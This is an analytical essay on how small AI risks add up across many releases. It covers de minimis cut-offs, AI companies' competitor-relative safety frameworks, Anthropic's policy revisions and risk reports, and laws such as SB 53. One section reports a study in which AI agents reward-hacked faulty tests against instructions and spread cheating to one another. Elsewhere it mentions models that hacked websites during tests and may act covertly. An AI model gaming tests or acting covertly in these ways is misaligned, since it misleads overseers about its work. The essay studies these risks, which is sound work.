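*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether humans would lose power at all. Even without wages, people who own capital could have AI invest it for them, and governments could tax the income AI systems earned. The leaders of the main AI companies and of powerful states would be especially hard to disempower, because few people would need to coordinate and they could ask truthful AI advisers for warnings. The author therefore thinks power is more likely to become concentrated among a few people. If developers solve technical alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, the author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a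 catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Ownership and taxation protect people only as long as the state enforces the rules, and the state is one of the institutions that would depend less on its citizens. Still, the post makes a good case that the loss of power would be uneven. That may be little comfort to most people, who could lose their influence either to AI systems or to the few who own them.

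Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit about the paper, suggests that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good. He points out that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution, which people generally do not regret. However, the aristocracy lost its influence to other people, so the comparison holds only if AI systems would use their power well or if their own interests matter morally. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might be a happy one, but worries that people could hand over control unintentionally, in a way that few would endorse.

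### How cheating spreads among AI agents

It is hard to test whether failures would spread through a whole society. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied the question on a smaller scale using AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act with little human direction. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

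Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the test, although the instructions forbade this.

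Seven percent of the agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

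Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

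Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted agent that cheated in every round. Agents could see the work of six neighbours, but no label showing whether it had passed. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat spread, 30 percent of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent where they posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

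Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. One OpenAI model accounted for about four-fifths of the agents, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and cheating on one is far less serious than causing a catastrophe.

The results do show that AI failures are not always independent. A shared flaw makes failures cluster without changing their average number, but in Vaid's experiments one agent's failure led others to fail, which also raised the average. Tests of these agents alone would have suggested that about 7 in 100 would cheat, but 94 in 100 did so after seeing a cheat accepted. More generally, models that assessors judge safe individually may be less safe together.

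### What a review of one system can miss

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates harms caused by one AI agent from harms that arise from several agents interacting and can't be traced to any one of them. Chin draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that small failures in a complex, tightly connected system can combine into a disaster even when every part seems to work as intended. According to Chin, leading developers typically base their tests of dangerous capabilities on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control, a list that leaves out gradual loss of control.

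Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of other agents during testing. For harm that builds up across society, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

Studying each product more carefully would not replace this. If damage accelerates, an assessor who examined one of the 100 news products alone would estimate its damage at $1 million, although it adds $199 million when the other 99 are on sale. If the tipping point is 80 products, even an assessor who took the other 99 into account would correctly find that the product added nothing. The same would be true of every other product, yet together they would do $10 billion of damage.

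## Cut-offs for negligible risk and why splitting defeats them

Many regulators judge risks one at a time and use a de minimis line to decide which to examine. In the United States, the best-known line is a 1 in a million lifetime risk of getting cancer. According to Adler, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies it to certain cancer-causing food additives, using the exposure of a person who eats more of the additive than 90 percent of consumers. Radiation regulators have a comparable line of about 10 microsieverts a year.

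Some cut-offs are much higher. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if it adds well under 1 in 1,000 to a worker's cancer risk over a career. Army engineers have designed many levees to withstand the "100-year flood", a level that floodwaters have a 1 percent chance of exceeding in any year. Someone who lives behind such a levee for 30 years has a 26 percent chance of seeing a larger flood.

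De minimis lines became attractive when scientists stopped assuming that carcinogens are harmless below some dose. If every exposure carries some risk, regulators cannot promise perfect safety and need another way to decide which risks are small enough to ignore. In *Dealing With Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, Whipple describes a de minimis line as a policy threshold that replaces the missing scientific one. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) reports that survey answers collected by Finkel and Johnson fit the usual line of 1 in a million. But someone who agrees that one risk of this size is negligible might still object to ignoring hundreds of them.

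The main purpose of a cut-off is to save attention. Adler argues that officials with unlimited time and mental capacity would have no use for one, since they could weigh every outcome by its probability. Real officials need short cuts, but nobody has a good method for telling which ones save enough effort to justify their errors, because comparing a short cut properly with the full analysis requires doing that analysis. Adler also warns that ignoring unlikely outcomes one by one can distort the result if their combined probability is substantial.

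A cut-off might also prevent absurd caution. Almost anything a person does could kill someone, so a ban on ever risking a death would lead to what Adler calls "moral paralysis". He doubts that a de minimis line solves this, because even driving carefully carries at least a 1 in a million chance of a death. Weighing risks against benefits works better. Adler imagines a polluting process that saves $70 million a year but causes 10 deaths, with individual risks as high as 1 in 10,000. A version with a hundredth of the risk and a hundredth of the savings would expose nobody to more than a 1 in a million risk, but it would still cause one death for every $7 million saved.

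### The splitting argument

Adler's warning about totals applies to every possible cut-off. Choose any cut-off above zero and any total risk short of certainty. The total can always be divided into equal, independent pieces that all fall below the cut-off. If the total is R and there are n pieces, each piece carries a risk of

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

As n grows, p approaches zero, so it eventually falls below the cut-off. A stricter cut-off only raises the number of pieces needed.

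| Total risk | Pieces needed to pass a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 | Pieces needed to pass a cut-off of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 203 | 20,203 |
| 50% | 6,932 | 693,147 |
| 99% | 46,050 | 4,605,168 |

A cut-off based on expected harm has the same weakness. If a project has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, splitting it into 2 million equal pieces gives each piece an expected toll of 0.0005 deaths.

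The risk from a single act can also be split by time. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year has about a 1 in 3.65 million chance of doing so on any one day. An assessor with a cut-off of 1 in a million would examine the risk if it were given for the whole year, but ignore it if it were given for each day separately.

Risk can also be divided among people. Whipple compares a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for 1,000 people with the same risk for the whole US population, which was then 230 million. The small group can expect one death in a thousand years, while the country can expect 230 deaths every year. A cut-off based only on individual risk treats the two cases alike. Critics therefore object that the size of a probability alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable.

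Derek Parfit makes a similar argument in section 27 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He allows that it may be irrational to consider a 1 in a million chance of killing one person, but thinks a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million people. If nuclear engineers ignored all chances of 1 in a million or less, he argues, each of a reactor's many components might have that chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe.

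If the engineers had, for example, 100 reactors with 100 such components each, they would run this risk a million times in 100 days, and the chance of a catastrophe by then would be 63 percent. Parfit concludes that no chance is small enough to ignore when the stakes are very high, or when people will take the chance very many times. Releases of powerful AI models may meet both conditions.

Splitting is less of a problem in some areas where regulators use these cut-offs. When one chemical reaches people through water, air and food, Whipple expects one or two routes to account for most of the exposure, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the exposure from the largest route. Regulators also tend to overestimate small risks on purpose, which leaves a margin when the risks are added up. AI developers have no such margin if they underestimate rare failures, as Schwarzer and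 Niekum's forecasts did for all eleven models they tested.

### Objections to any de minimis principle

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that cut-offs have no place in a theory of how people should choose. They first consider several ways of setting a cut-off. One is to ignore any risk no greater than the natural level, but some natural risks, such as the radioactive gas radon, are serious.

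Another cut-off ignores harms that nobody could detect. But whether people can detect a harm depends on the background risk. If a substance raises the risk of death from almost zero to 0.5 percent, investigators can identify the victims, but if it raises the risk from 10 to 10.5 percent, they can't distinguish the same number of extra deaths from random variation. A fixed numerical cut-off does not work either, because a sensible number depends on how many people face the risk.

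Lundgren and Stefánsson then present a dilemma about which group of people to consider. Suppose a new chemical gives each person in a country of 10 million a 1 in a million chance of dying. A town of 1,000 people can expect 0.001 deaths and might reasonably call the risk negligible. But if all 10,000 towns apply the cut-off separately, they ignore a risk that can be expected to kill 10 people across the country and is almost certain to kill at least one.

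The alternative is to apply the cut-off to the whole population over time. A regulator would then have to predict the chemical's long-term effects and the other chemicals that companies will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real decision-maker can do this. Even if one could, the cut-off would no longer save much effort.

This objection is strong against cut-offs as a principle of rational choice, but weaker against cut-offs as a rough tool. A regulator who expects between 100 and 400 AI releases in a decade can set the cut-off low enough that the total risk would be acceptable even with 400. This requires a forecast of the number of releases, but not a complete prediction of the future.

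The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006 that absolute moral rules face a similar difficulty. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, even to save many others. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to prevent it is to shoot him. He is probably a murderer, but he may not know about the danger. A defender of the rule might permit the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below some cut-off, such as 5 percent.

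Suppose a second skier threatens ten other people, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own. But shooting both skiers carries a 7.8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the rule forbids the two shots together.

One response is to accept that a set of acts can be wrong even though each act is permissible. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) uses this idea to answer the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who thinks two common beliefs conflict. The first is that it is wrong to give many people a small benefit instead of saving someone's life. The second is that it is fine to expose a person to a negligible risk of death in order to give that person a small benefit. With enough people, however, the negligible risks make a death almost certain, and each person gains only a small benefit.

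Kirkpatrick replies that Dougherty's argument confuses permission to take each risk with permission to take all of them. Outside the ethics of risk, two harmless acts can each be permissible even though doing both would break a promise. Separating the two permissions removes the contradiction and helps a single person who controls all the acts. It helps less when five developers share 200 releases, because each release may be permissible by itself, no developer makes all 200, and the distinction does not identify which developer should stop.

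### Measuring abnormality instead of probability

In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Martin Smith defends cut-offs based on how abnormal an outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, given the evidence. Winning a lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. If building materials had passed thorough tests for radioactivity and still released a lot of radon, that would need explaining.

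Under Smith's theory, a person may ignore every possibility whose abnormality exceeds a threshold and weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual. They may also weigh every possibility. Smith wants to prevent far-fetched possibilities from determining ordinary decisions. For instance, the route to one of two shops might pass closer to some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car and indirectly causing a nuclear war. If counted, that possibility could outweigh the prices at the shops and the length of the drive.

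Normic de minimis expected utility theory blocks the splitting argument. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) describes Smith's example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. The asbestos could be either of two types, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. With a probability cut-off of 1 in 15,000, the owner could ignore each type separately but not asbestos in general.

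Abnormality does not add up in this way. Finding one type or the other is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two. If asbestos in general is too normal to ignore, at least one of the types must be too. The same is true for any number of parts, so nobody can split a significant risk into parts that are all negligible.

The drawback of a cut-off based on abnormality is that negligible risks never combine into a significant one, so it cannot enforce a cumulative threshold. Suppose developers test every release so thoroughly that a catastrophe from any of them would need a special explanation, but each still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one. A catastrophe from at least one of 200 releases is then no less abnormal than the least abnormal of the 200 individual catastrophes, so a developer may ignore the total risk of 2 percent. With 50,000 such releases, a catastrophe would be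 99.3 percent likely, and the theory would still permit ignoring it.

On this account, whether a danger is negligible also depends on the kind of evidence behind the estimate. If a model occasionally gives a dangerous answer through a known random process, the danger resembles a lottery, and nobody may ignore it, however improbable it is. A more probable danger could be negligible if it would come as a surprise after careful testing.

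Smith's theory permits people to ignore abnormal risks but does not require it, and it allows a different threshold for each decision. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that a threshold that people can change for each decision gives little guidance on what to ignore. They also object that the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. For example, extreme levels of radon are both rarer and more harmful than ordinary levels.

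Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Knowing only that average radon levels are low would not make a high level abnormal enough to ignore, but a clear test result might. He accepts that the theory sometimes allows people to ignore extreme outcomes, and thinks this is correct in cases like the trip to the shop. That permission is harder to accept for AI developers, because passing a safety test could entitle them to ignore a catastrophe that the test might have missed.

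One objection applies to every cut-off that lets people ignore small risks completely. Two playground paints might be identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in a child with a rare condition. Someone who ignores that chance has no reason to prefer the safer paint. Smith suggests breaking such ties by counting all the risks, which gives the right answer here. But if the more dangerous paint is a cent cheaper, there is no tie to break, and someone who ignores the risk will still prefer that paint.

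### Caution in each decision and caution overall

Machines such as self-driving cars and automated nurses make the same kind of risky decision many times. When one takes a risk, it may be acting for its individual user or for those who control many machines at once, such as designers and regulators. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom it acts for the moral proxy problem, and argues that the two viewpoints call for different amounts of caution.

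Thoma's example is a computer that sends rescue teams to accidents. It can save one person for certain at one accident, or take a 50 percent chance of saving three at another. The riskier choice saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would prefer the certain rescue, and Thoma considers that reasonable. If a designer must choose one policy for 100 such decisions, the cautious policy saves 100 people. The riskier policy saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100, so insisting on the cautious policy seems unreasonable.

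The same reversal occurs in a driving example. If a car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Across 100,000 such decisions, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with only a 0.7 percent chance of killing more than 250.

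Thoma thinks designers have to choose between these viewpoints. People reasonably disagree about how cautious to be, which is a reason to let users decide for themselves. But a designer who lets every user be cautious can be almost certain that more people will die overall.

In Thoma's examples, caution about each decision leads to too much caution overall. A de minimis line can lead to too little. Suppose an AI agent makes 10 million changes a year to hospital medication records. Each change has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing a patient, and a human check that costs $1 would prevent the death. If every hospital ignores risks below 1 in a million, no change is checked, and the company that runs the agent can expect five deaths a year, with a 99.3 percent chance of at least one. Checking every change would cost $10 million, or $2 million for each life saved.

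Adler's example of the polluting process values preventing a death at $6 million. At that value, each change has an expected harm of $3, so a $1 check is worth its cost even for a single change. The hospital and the company reach different answers because of the cut-off, and would reach the same answer if they used expected harm instead.

Thoma's figures depend on the decisions being independent. Copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, and then the results do not average out over many decisions. In an extreme version of the rescue example, one unknown fact determines whether all 100 risky rescues succeed or all fail. The designer would then face an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody, and it would again be reasonable to save 100 for certain.

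### Ways to repair a cut-off

A regulator can fix the unit of assessment in advance, for example by treating a model, its updates and all its years of use as one release. Environmental law has similar rules against splitting up projects. Fixing the unit prevents a developer from dividing a year of risk into days, but it does not limit how many models developers release.

The regulator could instead add up the risks before applying the test. Suppose the limit is 1 percent for the decade and each release carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. The first 100 releases would pass and the 101st would fail, even though it was no more dangerous than the others. Developers would therefore have a reason to rush their releases. The regulator would also need to know about every company's releases, including releases in other countries.

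Scaling the cut-off to the expected number of contributions avoids this race. Whipple reports that the FDA already allows for accumulation by using strict criteria for food additives, while proposed cut-offs for radiation are typically higher because there are far fewer sources. But this approach depends on a good forecast. If a regulator planned for 200 releases and developers made 400, the total could reach nearly twice the limit. Planning for 400 would avoid this, but if developers made only 200, the stricter cut-off might have blocked some releases unnecessarily.

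Charging developers for every unit of risk removes the cut-off. A developer who split a 1 in 10,000 risk into ten parts would pay the same total, so splitting would not help. But a fixed price would not guarantee a limit on total risk, because developers could keep paying. Someone would also have to estimate even the smallest risks, which would take up much of the attention regulators hoped to save by ignoring them.

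## How AI companies judge one release at a time

AI companies decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many explain their method in a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous abilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will use if a model has them. These frameworks often call for an estimate of how much risk a model would add to some baseline, and the estimate depends on which baseline the company chooses.

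### Four baselines

The widest comparison is between a release and a world with no AI models. A company can also use the models available at a fixed date as the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Under the policy, whether those experts are needed depends on what a team could do with only the best models of 2023.

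Other comparisons use a baseline that changes as new models are released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares it with the company's own most capable model and concludes that it "does not advance the capability frontier". A company can also compare its model with a competitor's.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI. Starting in 2023, a company releases four models a year, and each one raises the chance by 5 percent. After 20 releases, the chance is about 2.7 times as high as at the start. The company could describe its 20th release in four ways.

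| Baseline | Yearly chance at the baseline | Increase by the 20th release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 in 10,000 | 165% |
| The company's last model of 2023 | 1.22 in 10,000 | 118% |
| The company's 19th model | 2.53 in 10,000 | 5% |
| A competitor's equally dangerous model | 2.65 in 10,000 | 0% |

All four figures are accurate, but only the first shows how far AI has raised the risk. A rule that lets each release add up to 5 percent to the risk of the one before would permit all 20. After another 20, the risk would be seven times its starting level. A rule that kept the risk below twice its level without AI would block the 15th release. The 5 percent rule also rewards companies for splitting up a release, because it would let them double the risk in 15 smaller steps but not in one.

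A competitor baseline can rise even faster. Suppose five companies take turns releasing models, four a year each, and every model may be 5 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. With 20 increases a year, the risk grows 2.7-fold in one year instead of five.

Companies still have a good reason to measure differences in risk. Catastrophes are so rare that the full risk from a model is hard to estimate, but comparing two risks can be informative even if both are uncertain. For this reason, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Their paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, is a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit.

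Other industries use comparisons too, but usually more strictly. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but the risk of a new system can never rise. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

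### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version in force in October 2025 | How other models affect the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
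| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous abilities and weaker ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model |
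| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers the help a model gives beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Under Meta's test, if two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model would count as critical, because the attack could occur using the other one instead. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

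Anthropic and OpenAI give the fullest reasons. Both argue that a company's safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. OpenAI says it must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, find that changing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind similarly says that some safeguards have much less social value if only part of the industry adopts them. Safeguards also take time and money, although no company openly gives competition as a reason in its framework.

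The argument has some merit. Suppose 100 people want help with a biological weapon, and one company's safeguards stop all of them. A competitor then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 90 of the 100 switch to it. The first company's safeguards now stop 10 people instead of 100, at the same cost. But if the company removes them, the number of people who get help rises from 90 to 100. That number would stay the same only if everyone had switched.

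For such misuse, Williams and colleagues write that the total stays unchanged only if bad actors know about the competitor's riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a would-be attacker might know only the more famous model, or lack the equipment to run one that has to be downloaded.

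These conditions matter less for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. If a competitor's chatbot sometimes encourages suicide, a company that removes its protections puts its own users at risk as well. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues point out that two models with a 1 percent chance each of causing it could carry roughly twice the risk of one, and that escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

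A company would also have to establish that its competitor's model has the dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, although some safeguards may be secret or invisible from outside. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

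Even accurate comparisons could weaken standards in two ways. In a "race to the bottom", one careless company lowers its safeguards and others quickly follow to avoid losing business. In the "boiling frog" case, many companies each make a small, defensible reduction, and nobody notices how much the total risk has grown. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would prevent it from undercutting a competitor, but would still let it lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

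The GovAI brief describes what the clauses permit but gives no example of a company using one, so its case against them is a prediction about incentives. The boiling frog effect, however, requires no recklessness or error. It arises whenever each company tests only its own increase in risk, because the increases add up.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. A broader clause replaced this in October 2024 and was still in the policy in May 2025. Under that clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in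 risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, changed the policy much more. Earlier versions had implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, from stricter measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

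Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which developers could all be safer if they acted together but none can achieve this alone. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the argument that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

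The argument is right to start from the total risk, but one developer's share may be large, about a fifth in the 200-release example. A pause would leave the world less safe only if competitors replaced what the developer gave up, or if the developer's research and influence would have prevented more risk than its models add. The policy gives reasons to expect such effects but does not estimate them. Whether replacement by competitors would also morally excuse a developer is a separate question.

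The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use this argument without disclosing it. Suppose Anthropic finds that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but decides to continue partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

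Normally, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have to approve the company's risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. But the policy does not limit how often they can do so, so they could approve a small increase in risk every few months for ten years without breaking it.

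Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with a model that capable can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched their protections. Anthropic makes no such promise for when competitors are close behind and careless, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

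In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund criticise several of these changes. They think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but still justifies a release would attract less attention. Other companies might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If collective action is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

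Their overall view nevertheless became more positive after a negative first reaction. The clause about competitors already gave Anthropic a way out of its old pause commitment. Keeping both the clause and the commitment would have encouraged the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would probably break, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover models used only internally. But they warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

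### Two meanings of "absolute risk"

In the GovAI brief, absolute risk means the total amount of risk, as opposed to the difference one model makes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, uses the phrase differently. There it means the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. (The July 2026 policy also uses it for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.)

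Under the February definition, a developer cannot call its practices safe merely because it is one of many or because its competitors are worse. If its models would be too dangerous when everyone copied them, the assessment should show this. The test also suits a company that hopes to set an example, since the result depends on what would happen if others followed.

But other developers' models may be more or less risky than Anthropic's. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, and each of four competitors' models carries 0.5 percent. If all five companies were like Anthropic, the total would be about 0.5 percent a year. With the competitors' higher risk, it is about 2.1 percent, roughly four times as high. If the competitors were safer than Anthropic, the test would overstate the total.

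The definition also does not specify a time period. A yearly risk of 0.5 percent for the industry adds up to 4.9 percent over a decade, and more if new developers enter the market. The definition could also miss dangers that arise only when different models interact. A cumulative threshold would have to cover the developers that exist, including the careless ones.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes its ratings of misalignment risk (the risk from AI systems that act against their developer's intentions) in words rather than probabilities. For the models in use in the summer of 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of AI systems acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

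The February 2026 report gave almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible", to the risk that a model would sabotage an organisation that relied on it. In a later update, Anthropic said the risk was still very low but higher than before. The company raised the rating to "low" in August 2026 and gave its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that models hacked real websites during tests in three cases, and that the company discovered this only in a later review. He adds that the claims in the August report would have supported a rating of "very low", but that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic's August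 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

Uncertainty is a good reason to raise a rating, but it also makes it harder to compare one model with the next. The August report describes an unreleased model, "Model 2", that is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's strongest public model. According to Axios, Anthropic was less confident in assessing this model because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. If a test no longer measures progress, its results won't show when a new model is more dangerous than the last one.

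Outside reviewers have checked some of these judgements. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which concerns models that could do or greatly speed up the work of human researchers. Anthropic had based its rating of this risk as "very low" partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, but agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests.

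METR also objected that the argument overlooked AI research speeding up greatly before it is fully automated. Any rule with a single high threshold has this problem, because if each model automates a little more of the work, the danger can grow considerably while every model stays below the threshold.

METR used extensive non-public data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

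*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of the August report, was based on much less information, relying solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Does anyone add up the risk?

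Anthropic's risk reports look beyond a single release. The February report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that it uses only internally. It rates four dangers separately:

| Danger | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research in key fields | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
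| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report then concludes that the risk from each danger is low, but gives no combined figure. Readers cannot calculate one because they don't know what probabilities "low" and "very low" represent.

The August report's section on misalignment defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from the covered models' misaligned computations, after allowing for safeguards. It excludes honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. Because this definition adds up contributions, splitting a model's work into smaller pieces would not reduce the total. Mowshowitz accepts the definition but says he does not know how to calculate that total. The definition also covers only current models, apart from ways they might corrupt their successors, so it leaves out most of the risk that later releases will bring.

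Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, or 20 to 40 reports in a decade. If "low" meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe before the next report, a figure used here only for illustration, every report could accurately rate the risk as low while the total risk over 40 reports reached 3.9 percent. If five companies each published 40 such reports and their risks were independent, the total risk would be 18 percent.

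An estimate of the industry's total risk could start with consistent assessments of whole companies. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of work by METR, describes a pilot of this kind, in which METR examined the risk of misalignment from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The estimate would also need a common scale, a stated period and an allowance for developers that did not take part.

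### What counts as one risk in law

The main laws that could correct for these gaps also start with the individual developer. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will "materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or damage above the act's threshold. This is better than Meta's test because a developer does not have to be the sole cause. If two models could each enable an attack, the developer of the one the attackers used could hardly claim that it contributed nothing.

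SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their risks, but it does not specify how large a contribution or a risk must be to count as material. A developer might argue that the risk from one release is too small to count, and every other developer could argue the same. The act also sets no limit on the risk that developers impose together.

The act excludes information that a model provides if people can already find it in substantially similar form in a public source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same dangerous instructions, so the baseline is closer to a world without AI in this respect.

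New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered severe harm "caused or materially enabled" by one large developer's use, storage or release of a model. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Both laws allow for several contributors to one disaster, but neither adds up the many small risks from different developers.

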